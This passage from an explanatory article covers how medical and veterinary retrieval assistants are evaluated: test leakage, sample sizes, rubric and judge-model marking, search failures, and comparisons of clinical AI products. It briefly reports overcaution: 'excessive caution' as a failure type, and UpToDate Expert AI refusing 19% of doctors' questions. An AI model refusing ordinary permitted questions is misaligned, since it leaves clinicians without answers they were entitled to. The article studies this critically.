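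| LiveMedBench | Online medical communities | 2,756 | List of criteria for each case | 39.2% |

The marking differs too much to rank the systems by these scores. But the two highest percentages come from tests built on reference documents, so the questions probably explain part of the gap.

### How answers leak into a test

A retrieval assistant should have the documents that answer the test questions, but it is a problem if the marking key or the developer's adjustments come from the same material. Ravindran and colleagues used the passages that AgroLLM retrieved as benchmark answers. If the search found a passage about the wrong crop, the benchmark answer would be wrong too, and an assistant that repeated it would pass. The team also checked answers by hand against the books, which should have caught some of these errors. Another part of the system corrects answers using rules and limits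 extracted from the same textbooks. It raised the score from 93.6% to 95.2%, or by about eight questions. The result shows that AgroLLM reproduces its textbooks well, but the team states that it did not evaluate the system as a tool for making decisions.

One remedy is to keep every document in the knowledge base but write the validation questions from some documents and the test questions from others. Splitting the questions without regard to source is not enough. One drug label might produce twenty questions, and a developer who adjusts the search until it finds that label for ten of them has probably fixed the search for the other ten too.

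Paraphrases cause a similar problem. "How much fenbendazole for a goat?" could be in the validation set and "Goat wormer dose, fenbendazole?" in the test set. A developer can convert all the questions into vectors, list the closest pairs across the two sets, and have a person move each group of near-duplicates into one set. All the cases from one farm or clinic should also go in the same set, because ten sick goats from one outbreak resemble each other far more than ten goats from ten farms.

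Training and test answers can also come from the same people. At most 23 vets wrote the answers in PetQA, so its training and test sets almost certainly have some authors in common. Kim, Ham and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models on the training answers and then tested them on the text questions. ROUGE, which measures shared wording, and BERTScore rose for all 14. However, agreement with the facts in the vets' answers fell for 11 of the models, and a judge model rated all 14 as less helpful. The team also read 100 of one model's answers to picture questions and found that the answers had become shorter, more generic and more cautious. The models had apparently learned how these vets write without learning to give better advice. Keeping all of a few vets' answers out of training and using them for testing would show how much of the gain in scores comes from style.

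This makes SheepDoctor's main result hard to interpret. Xiong and colleagues trained an older model, LLaMA2-13B-Chinese, on their sheep data and reported that it beat GPT-4o on BLEU (another measure of shared wording), ROUGE and BERTScore. In PetQA, further training raised such scores while the advice got worse.

Developers can also leak a test without copying anything, by using it to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions on the same 100 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. If luck affected each version independently, the best would score about 87% on average. Real versions share many of their errors, so the boost from luck is usually smaller. Mairittha and colleagues compared three models from 2024 on their pig diagnoses. Gemini 1.5 Pro led on the validation set, with 94.23% against 88.46% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o led by one case on the test set, with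 90.63%, and the team chose it partly for that result and partly for its speed and steadier confidence scores. Because the test result influenced the choice, the team would need new cases for an independent estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy. The usual remedy is to finish the system first, run the test once, and collect new questions for the next version.

Finally, a published test can end up in a language model's training data. All the PetQA questions come from posts that were on the public web by 2024, so the training data of any model trained since then may include them. Splitting test cases by date avoids this. LiveMedBench, which appeared in February 2026, adds new cases every week, so Yan and colleagues could score each model separately on cases from after its training data ended. Of 38 models, 32 did worse on these later cases than on the full set. The largest fall was 3.99%, for Kimi K2.

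Leakage is one explanation for this, but the later cases may also be harder or depend on newer guidelines. To distinguish between these explanations, Yan and colleagues gave six models retrieved medical evidence for cases from January 2026. All six improved, but by very different amounts. Qwen3-14B, a small model, rose from 8.68% to 15.47%, about the same as its score on the full set. GPT-5.2 rose only from 36.84% to 37.17%, still below its 39.23% on the full set. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain most of the small model's fall but little of GPT-5.2's.

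However, part of the improvement may come from how the cases were selected. The team kept only cases in which the doctor's advice was consistent with retrieved evidence, and it cites the same retrieval method for both steps. The description "contamination-free" also needs qualifying, because the cases go back to January 2023 and the headline 39.2% covers all of them, including many that are older than the model.

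### How many questions a test needs

The right number depends on whether the tester wants to estimate an average or find rare disasters. For an average, a rough formula is:

n = z² · p(1 − p) / h²

Here p is the expected share of correct answers, h is the margin of error on each side, and z is again 1.96 for a 95% interval. A tester who expects 90% and wants a margin of 3 percentage points needs about 384 questions.

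Rare errors need a different calculation. If a proportion r of answers contain a severe error, the chance of seeing at least one in n questions is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If a test finds none, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. The table uses the Wilson interval for the average and the exact version of the 3/n rule for severe errors.

| Questions | 95% interval if 90% are correct | Chance of seeing a severe error that occurs in 1 answer in 100 | Same, 1 in 1,000 | Highest plausible rate if none appears |
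|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 26% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 63% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 95% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 89% to 91% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

Going from 300 questions to 3,000 narrows the interval by only a few percentage points, but it greatly improves the chance of finding a severe error that occurs once in a thousand answers. Whether that is worth the work depends on how many people will use the assistant, because one that gives a million answers a year would make about a thousand such errors.

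The pig-disease test falls near the top of the table. GPT-4o got 29 of 32 diagnoses right, which gives an interval of 76% to 97%. The other two models got 28 and 27, so the differences are too small to rank the three. The marking was also generous. The assistant chooses between four diseases and "none of these", and Mairittha and colleagues marked it correct if the right diagnosis was among its top two choices. Choosing two of the five at random would score 40%. Of the 32 cases, 14 were porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome and 7 were foot-and-mouth disease, so a program that always gave those two answers would score 66%.

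The small numbers matter most for foot-and-mouth disease, which farmers must report. GPT-4o got all 7 test cases right but only 3 of 6 in the validation set. An assistant that missed a quarter of all cases would still get 7 out of 7 about 13% of the time. The test set also had only one case from outside the four diseases, compared with 30 in the validation set, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the assistant recognises an illness it does not cover.

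The table assumes that every question is independent and that the marker notices every severe error. Answers to questions about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, because one missed passage can spoil them all. If n questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions. With 300 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 107. If markers notice only half of the severe errors, 300 independent questions give a 78% chance of catching an error that occurs in one answer in a hundred, instead of 95%.

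Dangerous situations can be scarce even in a large test. Only 3.3% of the LiveMedBench cases, or about 91, are mainly about recognising an emergency. A tester can write extra questions on emergencies, drug residues and notifiable diseases and report their score separately, because mixing them into the average would misrepresent everyday use.

### Marking against one expert's answer

The simplest way to mark free-text answers is to compare each with an expert's answer. PetQA does this more carefully than the goat study did. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, splits the assistant's answer and the vet's answer into single statements. Precision is the share of the assistant's statements that the vet's answer supports, and recall is the share of the vet's statements that the assistant's answer supports. Each answer's score is the F1 of precision and recall.

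Kim, Ham and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current in 2025 and have since been overtaken. On text questions without retrieval, scores ranged from 0.482 to 0.569, and GPT-4.1 scored highest. On average, the vets' answers supported 53.5% of GPT-4.1's statements, and its answers covered 67.8% of the vets' statements. Models that could read pictures did worse on the picture questions. When the team added passages from a veterinary reference book, 12 of the 18 models improved on text questions, but the largest gain was 0.021.

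The team calls this score "factuality", but it measures agreement with one vet's answer, so it does not mean that nearly half of GPT-4.1's statements were false. The judge was told to use no outside knowledge, so the assistant's precision would fall if it added a true warning that the vet had left out.

The vets' answers were not always right either. A veterinary expert on the team read 100 of the pairs and found that 99 of the answers were relevant but only 85 were correct. The other 15 contained factual errors or statements that could mislead. With a sample of 100, the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from 77% to 91%. When the vet's answer is wrong, an assistant gains marks for repeating the mistake and loses them for answering correctly. The ranking of the models barely changed when the team used only the correct answers in the sample, with a rank correlation of 0.936 for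 factuality. Wrong reference answers are therefore a bigger problem for measuring how good an assistant is than for choosing between two of them.

PetQA also shows how little BERTScore separates good answers from poor ones. All 18 models scored between 0.715 and 0.746 on text questions. Qwen3-8B, the model used in the goat assistant, tied for the top score. However, its agreement with the vets' facts was 0.514, and a judge rated its helpfulness at 3.75 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower BERTScore but a helpfulness rating of 4.92.

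Marking against a single reference answer can penalise good answers when a question has more than one. The pig-disease assistant suggested tiamulin for black diarrhoea, while the reference document listed lincomycin and spectinomycin. The answer got 0.5 out of 5, although Mairittha and colleagues describe tiamulin as a valid treatment. Another answer recommended hydrogen peroxide for disinfecting water and got 1 out of 5 because the reference mentioned only chlorine. A better marking key would list all the acceptable treatments and any dangerous ones.

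### Marking with a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should contain and mistakes that it should avoid, with points for each. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, made this method prominent in medicine, with rubrics that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Yan and colleagues adapted it for LiveMedBench, where each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. They calculate the score for one answer as follows:

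Score = points for all the criteria that the answer meets / total of all the positive points

An answer "meets" a negative criterion by making the mistake it describes. Any score below 0 becomes 0, and the final result is the average over all cases.

The goat question from the start shows how this works, with points invented for illustration. Answer A gives the label dose and the six-day wait before slaughter. Answer B adds "Discard the milk for 48 hours". Answer C gives no dose, but warns against using the drug in milking goats and explains that only a vet can order a different dose.

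| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the label dose of 5 mg/kg | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives the 6-day wait before slaughter | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Warns against use in goats giving milk | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Explains that only a vet can order another dose | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives a milk discard time for goats | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 24 possible | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Score | | 42% | 0% | 58% |

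The rubric counts both the missing warning in A and the cattle figure in B as serious faults, whereas a similarity score does not. But the ranking depends on how many points each item is worth. If the milk warning were worth 4 points instead of 10, A would rank above C.

Turning negative scores into 0 also hides some of the harm. An answer that contained only "Discard the milk for 48 hours" would score −10/24, or −42%, which becomes 0, the same score as answer B. If an assistant gave answer C to half its users and this answer to the other half, its average would be 29% under the LiveMedBench rule, but 8% if the negative score counted in full. Rubric scores from two tests are comparable only if both treat negative scores the same way.

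Models' scores depend on the questions. Yan and colleagues compared four older models on two benchmarks, HealthBench and LiveMedBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52% on HealthBench and 16% on LiveMedBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came third of the four on HealthBench but first on LiveMedBench.

Writing rubrics takes experts a long time. For LiveMedBench, a small language model wrote all 16,702 criteria from the doctors' advice, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Two physicians then checked 292 of the criteria, and one accepted 96% of them and the other 91%. When the physicians marked answers themselves, their agreement with each other on individual criteria was 0.89 (macro F1, where 1 is perfect). GPT-4.1's agreement with them was fairly good, at 0.76. Because GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the top-scoring models, a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

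The rubrics also show what kinds of mistakes models make. Six models analysed in detail failed 38% to 50% of the accuracy criteria and 50% to 68% of the completeness criteria. Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 explain each model's 100 lowest-scoring answers and sorted the explanations into types.

| Type of failure | Range across six models, per 100 worst answers |
|---|---|
| Ignoring or failing to use the patient's details | 35 to 48 |
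| Applying guidelines too broadly or rigidly | 22 to 32 |
| Weak clinical reasoning | 7 to 36 |
| Missing, wrong or outdated knowledge | 0 to 17 |
| Misreading the question or instructions | 0 to 12 |
| Excessive caution | 0 to 8 |
| Fabrication and related errors | 0 to 6 |

The most common failure was advice that would suit many patients but not the one in question, such as recommending a standard drug to someone who should not take it because she is pregnant. This matters for retrieval assistants because even when a search finds the right guideline, the model must still work out whether it applies to the patient.

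The low figure for fabrication deserves more caution, because a rubric deducts points only for mistakes its author anticipated. An answer with an unexpected invented detail could keep a good score and stay out of the worst 100. The figures also describe only the worst answers, which may fail for different reasons than ordinary ones. For two of the six models, the categories add up to 123 and 133, so either some answers had more than one label or the table contains a mistake.

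### Language models as judges

Many teams now have a language model mark the answers, because it can read thousands of them overnight. How far its marks can be trusted depends partly on how narrow its task is. On 50 LiveMedBench cases, GPT-4.1's scores correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores when it worked through a rubric, but only at 0.26 when it gave a general mark for quality. Its general marks tended to be too high, and it missed serious errors such as ignored contraindications. Both correlations are uncertain with so few cases, but the difference is in the expected direction.

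PetQA raises a similar concern about general marks. To choose a judge of helpfulness, Kim, Ham and colleagues compared four models' ratings with human ratings on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's ratings matched the human ones best, but the correlation was only 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the newer GPT-5. GPT-4o and the human marker gave the same score to 58 of the sampled answers and were within one point of each other on another 38. Scores can be this close despite a low correlation if most answers get a 4 or a 5. Helpfulness ratings close to 5 out of 5 are therefore weak evidence that the best models give good advice, and the team also recommends caution.

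Judges can also disagree with each other. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, generated questions from simulated mental-health patients and collected 29,256 answers from three small medical or general models. Three other small models, or in one case the same one, then judged whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to seek medical care, or to get tests or see a specialist. To measure agreement, the team used Cohen's kappa:

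κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average was 0.118, and the best pair of judges reached 0.480, below the common minimum of 0.60 for human markers.

Simple percentages would have hidden this disagreement. On tests and specialists, two of the judges agreed on 97.58% of the answers, but their kappa was 0.000. Both nearly always said no, and they did not agree on the few answers that deserved a yes. The same can happen with dangerous advice. If two judges each flag 12 of 1,000 answers as dangerous, but never the same ones, they disagree about all 24 flagged answers. They still agree on 97.6% of the answers overall, while their kappa is about −0.01.

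Such disagreement between judges can reverse a study's conclusion. Liu and colleagues compared a model's answers to patients who wrote carefully with its answers to patients who paid little attention to detail. The answers advised the less careful writers to seek care more often according to OLMo's ratings, but less often according to Qwen's ratings of the same answers. Both differences were statistically significant. This means they are unlikely to come from the chance selection of questions, but it does not show that either judge is right. With thousands of answers, even a small, consistent bias in a judge's marking becomes significant.

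All three judges were small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and stronger models may agree more often. The recommendation to use several judges and publish their agreement still makes sense, especially when nobody has marked the answers by hand. But models can agree because they share the same mistake, so someone also has to compare a sample of their marks with those of experts.

### Experts who do not know which system they are marking

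Experts can recognise a valid alternative treatment, a missing warning that no rubric lists, or a sheep dose in an answer about goats. Their opinions about AI may also affect their marks, so they should not know which system wrote each answer. The tester removes names and distinctive formatting, shuffles the order, and mixes in some answers by vets or doctors. Length and style can still reveal which answers came from an assistant, so it helps to ask the markers afterwards which ones they thought a machine wrote.

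Two experts should mark each answer separately before discussing it, and a third can settle disagreements. The form should ask about dangerous content and missing content separately, because with a single overall mark, a well-written answer can score well despite giving a wrong dose. The published results should include how closely the experts agreed before discussion, because a difference of a few points between two assistants means little if the experts cannot agree on which answers are dangerous.

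Having two vets mark every answer is expensive but often affordable. If an answer takes five minutes to mark, each vet can mark 300 answers in 25 hours. For a larger test, model judges can mark everything while experts read all the answers that a judge flags and a random sample of those that it passes. The sample of passed answers shows which errors the judge misses, and it needs to be reasonably large. If vets read 60 passed answers and find no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors among passed answers could still be close to 5%.

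### What published studies measure

Few published studies of retrieval assistants in human health report all of this. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 157 studies published between January 2024 and May 2026. People marked at least some of the answers in 94 of them, but only 26 of those 94 reported how well the markers agreed. The review also counted 41 studies that used language models as judges, of which 15 described any measure to control the judge's bias. The reviewers recorded what each team reported, so some teams may have taken precautions they did not mention.

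Of the 157 studies, 45 (29%) formally evaluated safety. About half of those relied mainly on general ratings of safety or harm, and only 10 focused on specific clinical dangers such as drug contraindications, under-triage or unsafe prescribing. Nine studies examined how the system handles conflicting evidence, a problem an assistant would face if its library contained two different doses for goats. In 140 studies, researchers never tested the system in anything resembling normal work, and only three studies covered a deployed system.

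The reviewers also found that 116 studies did not test whether the retrieved passages supported the assistant's answers, and that only 12 teams checked whether the citations were correct. Only 47 studies measured the quality of the search separately from the final answer. In the other 110, a wrong answer could have come from a missing passage or from a model that misread the right one, and developers cannot tell from the published scores which problem to fix.

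## Finding which stage fails and whether retrieval helps

Suppose the assistant tells the farmer to throw the goat's milk away for 48 hours. If the search missed the warning about milk, the developer has to change the search or add documents, but if the search found the warning and the model used the cattle figure anyway, the developer has to change the model or its instructions. A tester therefore has to check each stage separately. The tester also has to run the model without retrieval, because it might have answered better with no passages.

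### Testing each stage

Kim and colleagues measure the search against the list of must-have statements for each question. They count a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one statement on the list, and they calculate three figures:

- Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant.
- The miss rate at k is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant.
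- Coverage at k is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports.

Here is an invented example with three questions and three passages for each.

| Question | Must-have statements | Passage 1 supports | Passage 2 supports | Passage 3 supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormer for a goat | 4 | The dose | The need for a vet's order | None |
| Question B | 2 | None | None | None |
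| Question C | 4 | None | Three statements | None |

Three of the nine passages are relevant, so precision at 3 is 33%. One of the three questions has no relevant passage, so the miss rate is 33%. Coverage is 50% for the goat question, 0% for B and 75% for C, an average of 42%. If the system kept only the first passage for each question, precision would still be 33%, but the miss rate would rise to 67% and average coverage would fall to 8%. These figures therefore mean little unless the tester also reports k.

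The goat question scores well on two of the measures, since two of its three passages are relevant and it does not count as a miss. Only coverage shows that the warning about milk and the wait before slaughter are both absent. None of the three measures shows how dangerous an irrelevant passage is. If passage 3 gives the milk discard time for cattle, it counts the same as a passage about storing the bottle, although it is much more likely to lead to a harmful answer. For drug questions, a separate count of passages about the wrong species or product would be useful.

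A tester can check how well the model uses evidence by looking at which passages it cites or by giving it the right passages by hand. Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without passages, 64 with its own search, and 90 when a vet picks the passages. Its search adds 4 correct answers, and a perfect search could add another 26. The developer would have to look for the cause of the other 10 errors in the model, its instructions or the documents.

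The run without passages has to use the same model, questions and marking as the run with them, so a score from another study can't replace it. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of US exam questions, when Kim and colleagues tested it, and 83.8% in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026). That difference of almost 17 points must come from how the teams ran the test, and it is larger than most of the effects of retrieval that either team found.

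The tester should also compare the two runs question by question. A rise from 60 to 64 correct answers could mean that retrieval corrected 4 answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 20 and spoiled 16. The tester should read the spoiled answers first, because the model answered those questions correctly without the retrieved passages.

### A test with 18 medical experts

Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test with 200 questions, 100 that patients had typed on an online consultation site and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. For each question, the models received 16 passages from a search of research abstracts, clinical guidelines, textbooks, a medical reference work and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements.

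| What the experts judged | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 30,800 |
| Does this reference in the answer come from this passage? | 26,032 |
| Is this statement in the answer true? | 15,970 |
| Does the answer contain this must-have statement? | 7,700 |

The search performed poorly, especially on the exam-style questions. These contain long patient histories, and the extra detail can lead the search away from the point of the question.

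| Search result at k = 16 | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | 40% | 26% | 33% |

So the models had evidence for only a third of what a good answer needed. With a single passage instead of 16, the miss rate would have been 63% for patients' questions and 82% for the exam-style ones. In one miss, a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people. The search returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama-3.1-8B then described the character.

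The models also chose badly among the passages they received. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant retrieved passages per answer, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited 28% (the paper gives 34% elsewhere). Both models also cited sources that the search had not supplied. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references, and the team could not trace 13% of them. For Llama, they made up 38% of references, and the team could not trace 77% of them. A model can use a passage without citing it, so these figures only approximate what influenced the answers.

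With retrieval, the answers got slightly worse on every measure.

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Share of statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Share of must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The 6-point fall means that 124 of GPT-4o's 200 answers contained no false statement, down from 136. Whether chance could explain this depends on how many answers got worse and how many got better. If 24 got worse and 12 got better, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time; if 50 got worse and 38 got better, about 24% of the time. The experts also agreed only moderately on which statements were true (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore gives good evidence that standard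 retrieval did not improve these answers, and weaker evidence that it made GPT-4o's answers less accurate.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the must-have statements by what happened at the earlier stages. The percentages show the share of these statements that each model included in its answer, first without retrieval and then with it.

| What happened to the evidence | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
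| The search found it and the model cited it | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| The search found it but the model did not cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| The search did not find it | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

When the search failed, Llama-3.1-8B left out statements that it had included when given no passages, apparently because of the other passages it received. For this model, the gain when the search worked was about as large as the loss when it failed, so a search that finds only a third of the necessary content is likely to do more harm than good. Part of the gain may be circular, because an answer that includes a statement is more likely to cite a passage for it.

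Some of the new errors were misattributions caused by the retrieved passages. The model took numbers that were correct in their original context and misapplied them. Without passages, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal because it used an upper limit of 25 ng/mL from a passage that did not fit the question. In another case, a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time. The retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard adult dose, and the model presented this as the safest dose.

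### Filtering the passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the main model unchanged. One is a filter, a second model that reads each passage and removes those it judges irrelevant. GPT-4o, used as the filter without special training, kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The team therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgements. The trained filter kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of what it kept was relevant. It still discarded about a third of the relevant passages, and on a drug question one of those could contain the only warning.

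The other repair replaces the search query with a draft answer that the model writes from memory. A patient's question may describe only symptoms, while a draft answer probably names a disease and a treatment, so its wording is closer to that of medical documents. On the MedQA questions, the share of retrieved passages that the trained filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%. However, if the draft names the wrong disease, the search may find evidence for the mistake.

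The team tested the repairs on five sets of exam questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with up to 16 passages.

| Exam set | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Filter and rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

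The paper's headline gains of 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA use the best of six values of k for each exam. With k fixed at 16, the gains over no retrieval are 9.4 and 7.0 points. These lower figures are more realistic because a developer would have to choose k before seeing the test results.

GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, the two harder sets. It gained nothing on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without help. Replacing the search method with keyword search or a newer embedding model made no consistent difference, while the two repairs helped with all three search methods. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) also found that textbook retrieval improved MedQA scores, and that it worked best when the system rewrote the query and re-ordered the passages.

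All these gains were measured on exam questions. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the experts' marking with the repaired system, so nobody knows whether the repairs would restore the statements missing from the free-text answers.

### Whether the model can use the right passage

A better search helps only if the model can use what the search finds. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this with 100 yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research. They chose questions for which a judge model decided that every search method had found enough information to answer. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. The table shows accuracy with keyword search.

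| Model | No passages | Relevant passages | Same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The passages helped the two Llama models but not the two Qwen models, even the one with 72 billion parameters. When the unrelated documents were added, all five models did worse than with no passages, and no better than guessing among three options. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 points, but the drop is too large and too consistent to be due to chance. However, adding twenty unrelated documents is a harsh test, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do much better.

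The main part of the study covered ten sets of questions, four search methods and four collections of documents. On multiple-choice exams, retrieval usually lowered the scores of the small models. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. On open questions, the average gain was at most about 1.2 points, but these answers were scored with ROUGE, which compares wording, so better advice might not have raised the score. Posts from Yahoo Answers helped about as much as medical textbooks did, which suggests that the models weren't learning much medicine from either.

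### Right answers without evidence

A model can also answer correctly when the search has failed. In *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026), the best system correctly answered 42 of 59 questions (71%) about US guidelines on preventive care, but the search had found the answer for only 34 (57.6%). The model must therefore have answered at least 8 questions correctly when the search had not found the answer.

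The paper divides the responses into four groups by whether the search found the answer and whether a judge model rated the response faithful to the passages.

| | Response rated faithful | Response not rated faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Search found the answer | 49.2%: effective use | 8.5%: information blindness |
| Search did not find it | 33.9%: "lucky guess" | 8.5%: correct rejection |

Sivakumar and colleagues describe the 33.9% as correct-looking answers without evidence, but not all of them can be correct. If they and the answers in the "effective use" group were all correct, the system would have scored 83% instead of 71%. The grouping depends on faithfulness ratings, not on whether the answer was right. The data support a smaller gap, about 14 points, between the share of correct answers and the share of successful searches. Even this is approximate, because a computer used text similarity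 to decide whether a passage contained the answer and may have missed passages that used different words.

The judge model gave the system an average score of 0.84 out of 1 for keeping to the retrieved passages, although the search had missed the answer to 42% of the questions. A developer who looked only at that score and the accuracy would think the search was working well. Correct answers from the model's memory are likely to become wrong when a guideline changes, and a reader who follows the citation will not find the claim there.

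*Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare* (Apawti, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, examined what happens when a search of Dutch guidelines for family doctors fails. It used about 195 factual questions and about 195 clinical questions that described a patient. A judge model checked each answer for several kinds of failure, and an answer could have more than one.

| | Factual questions | Clinical questions |
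|---|---|---|
| No failure detected | 71% | 38% |
| Search missed necessary information | 10% | 31% |
| Answer contained unsupported content | 14% | 30% |
| Answer misinterpreted a passage | 10% | 14% |

Apawti suggests that the search does worse on clinical questions because patients have symptoms, while the guidelines are organised by diagnosis and treatment. In one case, the question was about what the doctor should tell the patient to watch for, but the search found general information about influenza. Rewriting the query is meant to solve this same problem.

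Search failures and unsupported content often occurred together. On the clinical questions, 62% of the answers after a failed search contained unsupported content, compared with about 15% of the others. On the factual questions, the figures were 63% and about 9%. Apawti calls this fabrication and concludes that errors in the search lead to errors in the answer. But part of the link comes from the definition of fabrication, which covered any answer with less than 80% of its claims supported by the passages. A true answer from memory would therefore count as fabricated whenever the search had missed the evidence. The judge model did all the classification, and Apawti had little time to check its work by hand. The thesis is useful for deciding where to look first, but it does not establish how often such an assistant invents things.

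### Comparing whole products

Doctors choosing between products may care more about which one gives the best answers than about which stage fails. In June 2026, a team led from NYU Langone Health in New York compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two specialised assistants for doctors, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, in a paper published in *Nature Medicine*.

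*Medicine*, an article by Dennstädt on the German technology site heise, describes the three parts of the test. The systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench and 100 that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve US physicians, who did not know which system had written each answer, rated the answers to the doctors' questions for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity on a scale of 1 to 4. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, was tested only on the doctors' questions.

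| System | MedQA | HealthBench, out of 100 | Doctors' questions, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | | | 3.27 |

The general models did best in all three parts. The physicians' safety ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the systems, but in written comments the physicians often noted that answers from OpenEvidence and Google were incomplete and omitted safety-relevant information. A test with 100 questions could also miss a difference in rare dangerous errors. The researchers wrote that the clinical tools "are likely safe for routine use" but not superior, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

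UpToDate refused 19% of the doctors' questions, while the general models refused between 1% and 3%. UpToDate's average score is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on how the refusals were scored. If every refusal had scored 1 out of 4, its other answers would have averaged 3.68, higher than Gemini's overall score. If every refusal had scored 3, they would have averaged 3.21. A buyer would want to know the refusal rate and the quality of the remaining answers separately.

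The researchers caution that they cannot explain the result, because the companies do not publish how their products work, and that it is not a final ranking of all approaches. Specialised tools might do better in narrow fields or with a hospital's own procedures. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. The company complained that the general models had trained on the answers to the public benchmarks. Peer reviewers had raised the same limitation, and the researchers had responded by adding the 100 doctors' questions, to which the complaint does not apply. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had sought access to its system for a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate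 criticised the small sample, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 physicians saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. The main result for each system is its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, this was +24.7 for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

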